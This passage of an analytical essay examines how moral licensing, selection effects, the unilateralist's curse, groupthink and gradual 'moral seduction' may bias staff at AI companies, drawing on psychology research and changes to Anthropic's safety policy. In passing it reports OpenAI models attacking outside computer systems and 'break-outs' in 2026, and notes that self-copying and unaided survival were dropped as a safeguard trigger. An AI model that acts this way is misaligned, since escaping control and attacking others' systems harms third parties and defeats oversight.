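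Outsiders mostly welcomed the disclosure anyway. Raschka (2026) called it "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Kokotajlo, who had expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" He has strong reason to distrust OpenAI, so his praise is some evidence that the disclosure had value. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain why perplexity is a poor measure, and complained that it had stated a preference for capability tests without naming a concrete alternative.

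Amodei's November essay gave the disclosure one sentence. Zarkesh found this dismissive and argued that a company can't easily lead by example once it has alienated the people it wants to influence, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). But the sentence was a compliment that welcomed the figures as a step toward a yardstick for capabilities, according to another Chinese report, 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026). One sentence in an essay about legislation is weak evidence of reactive devaluation. Amodei might have said just as little if Google DeepMind had published the figures, or he might think that perplexity isn't a very useful measure.

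### Paranoia inside Anthropic, and suspicion of it outside

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic within weeks of Zarkesh's departure, made a similar observation. He told Axios that it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China," which could help justify pushing ahead. He hedged the remark with "sometimes" and "maybe," and he still owned OpenAI equity, but he had worked at both companies and could compare Anthropic's view of OpenAI with his own experience there.

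Some of the hostility comes from the companies' leaders. After someone leaked a memo Amodei had written to employees about a dispute with the Pentagon, Heath (2026) wrote that Amodei's "clear, abject disdain" for Altman stood out.

Rivals also suspect Anthropic's motives. In February 2026, Anthropic ran a commercial attacking OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman called the commercial dishonest and wrote that Anthropic wanted to control what people do with AI. A few months earlier, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had responded to an Anthropic report on cyberattacks by accusing the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was milder about OpenAI's advertisements and suggested that the company might feel it needed more revenue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei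 (2026) complains that when Anthropic advocates regulation, it is accused of hype and of trying to capture the regulators.

In each case, someone attributes a rival's decision to self-interest, while the rival gives a public-spirited reason. Anthropic says it supports regulation because AI is dangerous, and OpenAI says advertising lets it offer ChatGPT to people who can't pay. Both kinds of explanation could be partly true. Meta had a commercial interest in open models when LeCun defended them, but that doesn't make his accusation false, and regulation could hurt Anthropic's competitors. Executives also say things about competitors to win customers, so their public remarks are a poor guide to what they believe.

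The companies' critics can make the same mistake. Someone who has decided that Anthropic's talk of danger is marketing can dismiss the use of outside evaluators as publicity and attribute a delayed training run to a shortage of chips. If no concession could count in the company's favor, the critic's distrust no longer depends on evidence.

### When distrust is earned

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they didn't trust its leaders with safety. OpenAI later threatened departing employees' equity to keep them from criticizing it. People who remember this have good reason to be wary, and Zarkesh agrees that the distrust has historical causes. IT之家 reports that he was frightened at the time because OpenAI seemed careless about some risks, but that he now thinks he was also too prejudiced against Altman.

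A low opinion of OpenAI is therefore poor evidence of bias, and how that opinion changes is more informative. Suppose an Anthropic researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI sincerely wants to slow down, and that a sincere company would be twice as likely as an insincere one to publish its perplexity scores. If OpenAI publishes them, she should raise her estimate to 33%. She would still mostly distrust OpenAI, but she would be reasoning well. If she stays at 20% after every generous act and lowers her estimate after every scandal, she is probably defending a conclusion she already holds.

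The companies' leaders have sometimes declined to blame each other in public. After OpenAI's models attacked outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, Amodei wrote that dismissing the incident as "the failure of one company" would be a mistake, and that similar though less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He said every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. Altman replied that he agreed about the need to slow down and that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Reece (2026), who quotes the reply in *Pacing the frontier*, observed that the two men "don't agree on very much." Amodei's response suggests that Anthropic does not always try to make its rival look reckless, since it could have used the incident against OpenAI.

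Zarkesh and Coxon are also unusual witnesses because both left, and people who leave have their own reasons to believe that leaving was right. Zarkesh's opinion of OpenAI improved after he left Anthropic, which could be evidence of an earlier bias. But he also had new information, because he had spent three months having hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and OpenAI had then published its figures. He may have lost a bias, learned something true, or picked up the opinions of his new acquaintances. Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic but had the same conversations would make a better comparison, and Zarkesh does urge them to talk to people elsewhere in the industry.

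### Loyalty that makes people more careful

Group loyalty doesn't always favor the employer. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, King (2000) set out to challenge the claim by Bazerman and two colleagues that auditors are psychologically unable to be independent of their clients. King paired business students as managers and auditors, though the instructions avoided those words. In each round the manager chose how much of an investor's money to steal, and the auditor chose how far to trust the manager. More suspicion made the audit costlier but raised the probability of catching the theft, from 29% for a trusting auditor to 42% for a moderate one and 53% for a suspicious one.

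The table gives the average payoff for each combination, with the auditor's first and the manager's second.

| Auditor | Manager steals 48% | Manager steals 70% | Manager steals 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 22.3 / 46.8 | 8.5 / 58.8 | −3.7 / 66.0 |
| Moderate | 21.1 / 32.9 | 9.8 / 35.8 | −0.2 / 33.6 |
| Suspicious | 17.9 / 20.6 | 8.8 / 15.6 | 0.7 / 5.0 |

Trusting the manager earns the auditor the most if the manager steals as little as possible, but a trusted manager earns the most by stealing as much as possible. The auditors found out what their manager had been doing only after 18 or 19 rounds.

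King then varied two things. Some managers could first play five "Get Acquainted" rounds in which both players earned a fixed 50 cents whatever they did, so managers could look honest without losing money. Before later rounds, these managers could also send a message promising to steal the minimum. Separately, some auditors became a team by introducing themselves, wearing name tags, choosing a team name and taking a quiz together. King told them he would post the name of whoever ended up with the highest damages. Each of the four combinations had 11 pairs.

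Among auditors without a team, those whose managers had courted them were more trusting than those whose managers couldn't communicate, and the managers who had courted their auditors stole more. King counted this extra trust as the self-serving bias, and it disappeared among auditors in teams. Even when managers couldn't communicate, auditors in teams were less trusting than auditors without one, and their managers stole less.

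The experiment was small, with forty-four pairs, and the pairs weren't fully independent because some trained managers could play in more than one session. The team treatment also combined friendship with the threat of public embarrassment, so King can't say which of them worked. A list of names on a board might have been enough by itself.

The auditors' team loyalty helped because the team consisted only of auditors, who lost face if a manager fooled them. At an AI company, colleagues may admire someone who defends the company and lose nothing if she turns out to be wrong. Suspicion in King's game also led auditors to check more carefully, which made theft less profitable, whereas a suspicious AI developer may just build faster.

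A professional group could help counter this bias if it drew members from several companies, could examine their work, and thought less of those who excused their own employer. AI researchers already have some loyalties that cross company lines. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). But signing a letter with competitors is much easier than telling one's own managers that a competitor has the better safety plan, and auditors' long-standing professional bodies and ethical codes did not prevent Arthur Andersen's collapse.

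Members of a profession can also share a bias. Regular contact with people at OpenAI might stop an Anthropic employee from thinking that all the researchers there are reckless. It would be less likely to make her doubt that someone will build the technology anyway, since nearly everyone she met would be building it.

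## Moral licensing and the comparison with something worse

An employee who believes that her company is the lesser evil can use that belief to excuse a lot of what it does. Suppose OpenAI releases a model after less testing than it had planned. She can remind herself how much safety research the company has published. This would be *moral licensing*, which means feeling freer to do something questionable after doing, or pointing to, something good. She can also remind herself that a more reckless rival would have tested the model even less. This would be *advantageous comparison*, which means making one's conduct look acceptable by comparing it with something worse. Nobody has tested for either effect in an AI company.

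### Credits and credentials

*Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) distinguishes two ways in which a good deed might free someone to do a bad one. With moral credits, the good deed makes up for the bad one. With moral credentials, the good deed makes the next act no longer seem bad. A manager at Google DeepMind who thinks "we've done so much for safety that one rushed launch is acceptable" is relying on credits. If she thinks "we take safety seriously, so this launch can't really be rushed," she is relying on credentials. Credentials matter more for the lesser-evil claim, because people who rely on them don't notice that they are doing anything wrong.

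*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reported the original experiments. In one, 132 Princeton students picked one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The applicant with the best record was a woman, a Black man or a White man, depending on the group, and the other four were always White men. The students then considered a second job, either negotiating with building contractors for a cement company or serving in a small-town police force whose officers told racist jokes. They rated whether the job suited one gender or race better, on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 strongly favored a man or a White officer. Students who'd had the chance to hire a woman or a Black man averaged 4.8, and the rest averaged 4.4.

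The students apparently took their choice of the star applicant as proof that they were fair. It was weak evidence, since anyone who just wanted the best person would have made the same choice.

In another experiment, some students answered the police question for a second experimenter, who didn't know whom they had hired. They favored a White officer about as much (4.8) as students who answered both questions for the same person (4.9), and more than students without credentials (4.2). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials reassure people about themselves as well as protecting their reputation. But the experiment had only 30 students, split into three groups. In a separate experiment, where students earned credentials by rejecting sexist statements, the effect appeared only in men.

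### Credit for misdeeds that nobody committed

People may feel licensed even when they haven't done a good deed. *Inventing racist roads not taken* (Effron, Miller and Monin, 2012) reports six experiments that tested whether White participants felt licensed by racist things they could have done but didn't. For example, some students had an opportunity to accuse a clearly innocent Black suspect of a crime, and none did. Participants who'd had a racist alternative felt they had more evidence of their own virtue. They also showed less racial sensitivity, and were more likely to favor White people over Black people when giving their views on hiring and on dividing up money.

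Effron (2011) reports in *The immoral road not taken*, a dissertation on the same hypotheses, that the effect on hiring appeared only in people with relatively prejudiced attitudes. So the license seems to have let people act on a preference they already had. An AI executive who doesn't want to rush a launch probably wouldn't start wanting to because she remembered refusing a worse one.

In the other three experiments, people who felt morally insecure exaggerated the misdeeds they had avoided. Freethought Blogs' *…I took the road most comfortably travelled by…* (2013) describes the procedure. Participants chose whom to accuse from a set of suspects, and all the Black suspects were plainly innocent. They then rated statements about race and crime. Some statements were so racist that they were easy to reject, while others were ambiguous enough to make people worry about how their answers looked.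 The worried participants remembered passing up more chances to accuse a Black suspect than they'd really had. In the last two experiments, the suspects' race was unclear from their photographs, and participants who felt threatened remembered the suspects as looking more stereotypically Black.

*Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency* (Effron, Epstude and Roese, 2024) describes an experiment in which dieters who expected to eat freshly baked cookies similarly exaggerated the unhealthiness of foods they had previously turned down.

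People at AI companies can remember many misdeeds their company avoided. Anthropic, for instance, held back the first version of Claude in 2022. That may well have been responsible, and an employee can fairly count it in the company's favor. But she should be suspicious if releasing that version seems more dangerous to her each time Anthropic is about to do something that makes her uneasy. A critic who turned down a well-paid job at OpenAI also has an avoided misdeed to remember, and might feel freer to exaggerate OpenAI's failings in public.

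However, Effron, Miller and Monin's participants were thinking about what they themselves could have done, while the lesser-evil claim is about what somebody else would have done.

### Choosing what to compare with

The psychologist Albert Bandura listed advantageous comparison among eight ways people set aside their moral standards. Of the experiments Effron and colleagues describe, the closest to the lesser-evil claim concerns American soldiers' abuse of Iraqi prisoners. Americans felt less outraged about the abuse when researchers prompted them to imagine whether Saddam Hussein, Iraq's deposed leader, would have done worse.

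Effron and colleagues argue that imagined alternatives lend themselves to motivated reasoning even more than facts do. People have to find facts, but they can make up an alternative, and nobody can rerun history to prove them wrong. People can also decide how much an alternative should count. Supporters of Donald Trump and Joe Biden who agreed that a catastrophic cyberattack had nearly happened under Biden still disagreed about how much to blame him for it. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic might likewise agree that both companies' break-outs in the summer of 2026 could have ended much worse, but hold this against only the other company.

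Avoiding something worse can be a good excuse, but only if the worse thing would really have happened otherwise. A doctor who amputates a leg to save a patient's life has a good excuse. Saddam Hussein's rule doesn't excuse American soldiers' abuse of prisoners, because he had already lost power and the realistic alternative was for the soldiers not to abuse them.

An employee of the invented company A could easily make the wrong comparison. If she compares A's 15% chance of causing a catastrophe with its rivals' 23%, she will think that A makes the world eight percentage points safer, even though its entry raised the total from 20% to 20.6%. If longer testing could cut A's figure to 12% without reducing its 30% chance of coming first, the total would fall to 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 23% = 19.7%. That is below the 20% without A, so its participation would be justified. But as long as the employee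 compares A only with its rivals, she has no reason to ask for longer testing.

### How well licensing holds up

In 2015 the evidence for moral licensing looked fairly good. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If behavior follows a bell curve, this means about 62% of people with a license behaved worse than the average person without one.

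But those studies averaged only about 81 participants. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, would detect a true effect of 0.31 less than a third of the time. Blanken and colleagues also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, as one would expect if researchers and journals tended not to publish studies that found no effect.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct the estimated effect for publication bias. One method reduced it to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and another reduced it to 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspected that the first estimate might be too low and the second too high. A later meta-analysis by Ferguson and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect at 0.11.

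Attempts to repeat the experiments have been less successful. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, reran Monin and Miller's experiment with the five applicants after reviewers had approved their plan. Chambers (2024) recommended the finished study under the title *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*. Rotella and Barclay (2020), in *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*, had also found no effect.

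The broadest test came out of a graduate seminar taught by Leif Nelson and Don Moore, who also co-wrote the auditor study. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested 25 findings by picking studies at random from the literature and repeating them online with two and a half times as many participants.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
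| The opposite (a good deed led to better behavior) | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

This is hard to dismiss because the studies were selected at random, so nobody could pick out the weakest ones. One of the procedures Donnelly and colleagues list closely matches the race statements in Effron, Miller and Monin's later experiments. The two findings that showed licensing were about other things, and one of them was only marginally significant. However, some materials were out of date, since people may read a statement about race differently a decade later. Donnelly and colleagues also report that Many Labs 3, a large replication project, did reproduce a result from Monin and Miller's paper, with a smaller effect.

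Running everything online may have been a bigger problem. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, found an effect of 0.65 when others observed participants' decisions and 0.13 when nobody did. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 with observers and about zero without them. The figure for observed participants is based on only 11 results from 546 people, and its margin of error runs from zero to 0.79. The meta-analysis also couldn't randomly assign which experiments had observers, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

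If licensing depends on an audience, it is mostly about reputation. It would help explain what an AI company thinks it can get away with after a well-publicized safety announcement, but would be a poor explanation for what an employee sincerely believes when she is alone. Monin and Miller's experiment with the second experimenter suggests that licensing doesn't need an audience, but it is far too small to outweigh the later evidence.

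### When one good deed leads to another

A good deed can also lead people to do more good deeds, which psychologists call moral consistency. Someone who gives blood may start to think of herself as a donor and give again. Donnelly and colleagues found moral consistency more often than licensing, mainly in studies of charity and the environment.

They say it isn't well understood whether a good act will lead to licensing or consistency, but they list several factors that might decide it. Licensing seems more likely after a recent, specific act, and consistency more likely when people think about the distant past or their general character. People who feel they have made progress toward a goal may relax, whereas people who feel committed to it may keep going. Sacrifice may matter too, because it is better evidence of what someone values than a gesture that required none. By that reasoning,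 the safety choices that Amodei says cost Anthropic money should commit the company more strongly than an announcement that cost it little. These findings come from the same literature that has replicated so badly, so they are better treated as guesses.

A review that Effron co-wrote also suggests that licensing is most likely when people take a good deed as a sign that they aren't immoral, but not as a sign that morality is central to who they are. Licensing would then be less likely at Anthropic than its critics might expect, since many of its staff joined because they cared about safety. It would be more likely in a product team at Meta that funded a safety study mainly to answer accusations of recklessness.

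Outsiders seem to use different rules when deciding whether to excuse a wrong. In *Letting People Off the Hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010), people more readily forgave a blatant wrong if the wrongdoer had previously done good in an unrelated area. A wrongdoer who had done good in the same area looked like a hypocrite and got no such benefit. If careless testing at Anthropic let a model cause serious harm, outsiders might therefore be more forgiving because of its founders' pledges to charity, but not because of its safety research.

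### Good works and misconduct at work

Most licensing experiments study individuals making small choices, but a few studies have looked at organizations. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, the economists List and Momeni hired people for a real but temporary job transcribing 10 images of about 30 German words each. The workers didn't speak German (Conversable Economist, *Moral Licensing*, 2018). Some learned that their employer also did good works. In the published version of the paper, with more than 1,500 workers, this increased the number who shirked their main task by 24%. In an earlier version, with more than 3,000 workers, the increase was 20%.

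That is a large field experiment with real work and random assignment, so it is better evidence than most of the laboratory studies. But it doesn't apply directly to AI developers. The workers cheated their employer, whereas a frontier developer that cut corners on safety would put everyone else at risk. People on a short online job may also feel little loyalty to whoever hired them.

Burbano and Chiles (2018) found the opposite in a survey of full-time American workers, who said they would be less willing to lie to an employer that did good works because they would feel worse about it. But people often predict that they will behave better than they do, like the students who overestimated how likely they were to buy daffodils.

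A study of whole companies comes closer to the AI case. In 2013, Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong reported that among 49 Fortune 500 firms, those that did more good works tended to treat some of their stakeholders worse afterwards. The link was stronger when the chief executive made a point of looking moral in public. But the firms weren't randomly assigned to do good works, so the link may not be causal. For example, an oil company may both fund more nature reserves and spill more oil than a software company, without the reserves having caused the spills.

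### Licensing or consistency at an AI developer

If licensing affects a developer that funds a lot of safety research, the company should test its next model less, or grant itself more exceptions to its own rules, soon after a big safety grant or a celebrated paper. If consistency is at work instead, the same events should make it more careful.

The public record can't settle whether moral licensing influences AI developers. Anthropic published safety research for years and then dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but competitive pressure could explain that as well as licensing could. More capable models also call for more safety research and create more opportunities for things to go wrong, so both could increase even if neither affected the other.

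A good deed can come before a questionable one without causing it. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that people who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate, first tried to establish that they weren't racist. A company that had already decided on a controversial launch might likewise announce a safety grant the week before.

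A developer could look for licensing in its internal records by checking whether it cut planned testing short or approved exceptions more often after its safety announcements than before them. The dates on which conferences accept its safety papers would be especially useful, because the company doesn't choose them. If managers approve more exceptions in the weeks after an acceptance than in the weeks before, licensing becomes more plausible. But a company releases only a few major models a year, so it might need several years of records to detect a difference.

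An experiment with staff would be faster. Researchers could ask employees to judge an ambiguous decision, such as cutting a model's testing from six weeks to four because a rival was about to launch. A third would first read about their company's safety research, a third about a reckless release the company had decided against, and a third about its new office. Licensing predicts that those who read about the research or the avoided release would be more forgiving of the shorter testing than those who read about the office, while consistency predicts that they would be stricter. Half of each group could answer anonymously and half in front of colleagues, to test whether an audience affects their judgments.

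The difficulty is finding enough people. For a standard 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a study would need about 165 people in each group if the effect is 0.31 standard deviations, as Blanken and colleagues estimated, or about 1,300 if it is closer to the later estimate of 0.11. Three groups of 1,300 would take most of Anthropic's staff.

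## How an organization reinforces its members' bias

Most of the experiments so far tested people one at a time, but employees of a frontier developer form their opinions together. Their shared opinion can end up more biased than the ones they arrived with, even if nobody at the company changes their mind.

### Who joins and who leaves

Suppose an AI company offers jobs to 1,000 qualified researchers, half of whom accept its claim to be the lesser evil. Of the 500 who accept the claim, 60% take the job, compared with 10% of the 500 who doubt it, so the company starts with 300 believers and 50 doubters. Each year 5% of the believers and 30% of the doubters leave. After three years about 257 believers and 17 doubters remain, so 94% of the staff accept the claim, compared with half of the researchers who were offered jobs.

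Now suppose the claim looks much weaker, and only 200 of the 1,000 accept it. If people join and leave at the same rates, 79% of the staff who remain after three years will accept it. A new employee would find that about four in five of her brilliant colleagues accept a claim that nearly nine in ten equally brilliant outsiders reject. These numbers are invented, but they show why agreement inside a company is weak evidence for a claim.

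In real companies, some people join despite serious doubts, as Carlsmith did, and others mostly want the salary. Selection is probably weaker at Google or Meta, where many people would work regardless of their views on AI risk, than at a company that recruits on its safety mission. Believers may also know more than doubters. Selection also happens when people leave. When the Amodeis' group left, OpenAI lost some of the people who trusted it least, so the remaining staff would have agreed with one another more even if none of them had changed their minds. The same kind of selection fills a nonprofit that campaigns against AI companies with people who reject the claim.

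A company's staff could all overrate it without any of them engaging in motivated reasoning, because the company mostly hires and keeps people whose honest mistakes are in its favor.

### The most optimistic group acts

Self-selection is even stronger among founders. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who could each take some action that affects everybody. They all want what is best for the world, and each will act if she thinks the action would do more good than harm. Their estimates contain random errors, so whoever acts tends to be the person who most overestimated the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

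Let *V* be the true value of the action, *N* the number of people who could take it, and *F*(*x*) the probability that one person's error is smaller than *x*. If *V* is negative, the probability that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

If people's errors in judging an action follow a bell curve and the action's harm is as large as one standard deviation of those errors, a single decision-maker goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

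Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. The winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, 2016).

One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples closely resembles the lesser-evil claim. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might make a very powerful bomb and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on one, so he told his colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

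The curse partly supports the lesser-evil claim. If enough groups can build a dangerous technology, one of them probably will, so a careful group achieves little by refusing. But the curse should also make the founders of an AI company suspicious of their own estimate. Many rich people and capable researchers could have started a rival to Google's AI lab in 2015, but almost none did. Many had never considered it, but some had presumably decided it was a bad idea.

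The remedy is to ask what the action would be worth if everyone else who could take it had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people when good and bad actions are equally common and errors in estimating an action's value are as large as the typical stakes. A lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. If there are two decision-makers, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and if there are four, only on an estimate above 1.

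This model fits starting a race better than joining one. It assumes that the value of the action doesn't depend on who takes it, but Anthropic's founders thought it mattered a great deal who built AI, and other companies were already building it in 2021. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also points out that history doesn't clearly support going along with the majority, which Bostrom and colleagues concede, and that some very good ideas looked foolish to everyone except the person who tried them.

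The same mathematics applies to agreements that need everyone's consent. If a pause works only when every frontier developer joins, the developer with the lowest opinion of the pause can block it.

### Why denial spreads

Selection leaves people's beliefs alone. In *Groupthink (Bénabou, 2013)*, by contrast, colleagues affect how willing each person is to face bad news. The economist Roland Bénabou built a mathematical model in which people work on a joint project and each chooses whether to keep working (an effort of 1) or stop (an effort of 0). Each person's eventual payoff is

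*U* = *θ* × [*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × average effort of the others]

Here *θ* is how much good the work does, and is negative if the project is harmful. The share of a person's payoff that depends on her own work is *α*, so 1 − *α* is the share that depends on her colleagues.

Everyone then receives the same news about *θ*, which they can accept or explain away. While they wait for the outcome, their expectations are pleasant if they think the project will succeed and frightening if they don't. Denial makes the wait more bearable, but leads people to keep working when they should stop.

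Suppose *θ* is 10 if the news is good, which happens 80% of the time, and −10 if it is bad. Only a fifth of each person's payoff depends on her own work. Working costs her 1, and looking forward to a payoff, or dreading it, counts a quarter as much as the payoff itself. One day the news is bad.

If an engineer's colleagues accept the news, they stop working. If she accepts it too, she also stops, and her total is 0. If she talks herself out of it, she loses 1 from the effort of working and 2 from the damage she does, but gains 2.5 from hope, a quarter of the 10 she expects. Her total is then −0.5, so she is better off accepting the news.

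If her colleagues are in denial, they keep working. If she accepts the news, she stops, but she still loses 8 from their work and another 2 from dreading that loss, for a total of −10. If she joins them in denial, she loses 1 by working and eventually another 10, but she feels hopeful while she waits. She knows that she tends to ignore bad news, so she can't fully trust her optimism and falls back on the original 80% odds. Those odds give her an expected payoff of 6, and hoping for it adds 1.5, which brings her total to −9.5.

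| The engineer | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues are in denial |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the news | 0 | −10 |
| Denies it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

A member does best by copying her colleagues, whether they are realistic or in denial. The same people with the same evidence can therefore settle into either realism or denial, though denial leaves all of them far worse off. Someone working on the project alone would get 0 by stopping and −8.5 by continuing, so she would have no reason to deceive herself.

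Denial spreads because other people's mistakes make the truth more frightening. If colleagues' misplaced optimism helped her instead, as it might if she sold a decent product in a weak market, it would make bad news easier to face, and denial would limit itself. Bénabou shows that, for some strength of feeling about the future, both realism and denial can sustain themselves if

(1 − *q*) × (*θ*_H − *θ*_L) < (1 − *α*) × (−*θ*_L)

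where *q* is the chance of good news and *θ*_H and *θ*_L are the values of *θ* after good and bad news. In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 8. Denial becomes more likely as people's fates become more closely tied together. It also tends to travel down a hierarchy, because a manager's mistakes usually hurt her staff more than theirs hurt her.

Being unable to escape is therefore central to the model, and an OpenAI engineer would find escape unusually hard. She may be waiting to sell her shares, and her reputation depends partly on how people remember the company. She could give up both and resign, but if OpenAI builds something catastrophic, she will suffer from it wherever she works. If she believes that someone will build the technology anyway, she can't expect to be safe even if OpenAI stops.

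Bénabou's model doesn't fit AI companies perfectly. Their staff talk about catastrophe constantly, so any denial would have to concern something narrower, such as whether their own company is making it more likely. A worried engineer can also do more than stop working and wait. If she can persuade her managers to delay a launch, she benefits from facing the facts in a way that the engineer in Bénabou's model never does.

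Nobody has tested the model in an AI company, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He relied partly on cases that had ended badly. Enron's employees kept on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, although they could have sold at nearly any time. He also cited Cheng and colleagues, who found that managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely than outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. This finding is good evidence that many insiders sincerely believed in what they were selling, but it doesn't show that they got the belief from one another.

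### One small concession at a time

A group's beliefs can also shift because of what it has already done. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call this *moral seduction* in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). They describe pressures that build gradually and lead professionals to slant their conclusions, usually without realizing how compromised they have become.

Their example is an auditor who lets a client use an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. The next year she feels she has to justify that decision, so she overlooks something just past the edge. In the third year she approves a clear violation, because objecting would mean admitting she was wrong twice. By the fourth, she and the client are covering up what they did. She would probably have refused if the client had asked for all of it at the start.

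Each concession is tempting because refusing brings immediate and certain harm, such as an angry client or a lost account, while the harm from giving in is uncertain and distant. Moore and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. An employee who would never suggest weakening a safety rule might therefore accept a colleague's proposal to weaken it.

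Moore and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, not as an experimental result. Some people at Andersen did notice the problem, but the firm's most senior managers overruled the recommendations its internal standards group made on Enron.

The theory is also hard to refute. When US regulators held hearings on auditors in 2000, they looked for an email or memo that proved deliberate corruption. Moore and colleagues argue that such a memo may never exist, because auditors who sincerely believe their own conclusions have no corrupt intent to write down. Unbiased auditors don't write such memos either, so telling moral seduction from good judgment requires looking at the whole series of decisions.

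### Anthropic's route to the frontier

Anthropic's strategy changed a lot through small steps. Amodei writes that AI's risks once made him wonder whether he should be working on it, a question he calls "haunting." One of his conclusions was that the danger depends on how people build and govern AI, so asking whether to build it isn't enough. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

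In 2022 Anthropic chose not to release the first Claude. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat its rivals on most common tests. Some employees later said that staying behind had never been an explicit policy. By 2026 Amodei was arguing that his strategy works better when Anthropic is in the lead, and Zarkesh's letter described a company that favored having AI help build its own successors.

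One can easily think of a respectable reason for each step. Safety researchers need advanced models, building those models takes revenue, customers want the best model, and rivals copy the leader. But an Anthropic employee in 2022 might have been horrified by a proposal to go straight to the last step, as the theory of moral seduction would predict.

Anthropic had held Claude back, but the commercial race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. That gave Anthropic a real reason to think that holding back achieved less than it had hoped. Because the company never published a rule against leading, nobody can identify a specific point at which it broke one.

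### Six revisions of a safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, is easier to test because it is in writing. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the revisions up to version 3.0, and a page from Anthropic (2026) describes the next few.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
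| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months of model improvements, not three; the ability to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers stronger safeguards | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No need to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | A new threshold for helping state weapons programs |
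| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause; the strongest security becomes a recommendation for the whole industry | Regular reports on overall risk; a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | – | A clearer statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | – | Trustees can request outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |

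Anthropic loosened some of its rules just as they became inconvenient. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and responded by extending the interval between tests to six months. It removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the same month that it first had to meet that standard.

It gave sensible reasons for both. It said that testing every three months was rushed and that the delay had improved the tests. It also argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft wasn't the main danger at that level. Each explanation is fairly convincing by itself, but the auditor's first two concessions were too.

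On the other hand, Anthropic kept a public record of the changes and made several rules stricter. The auditor in the example did neither.

### The end of the pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 dropped that language nine months later.

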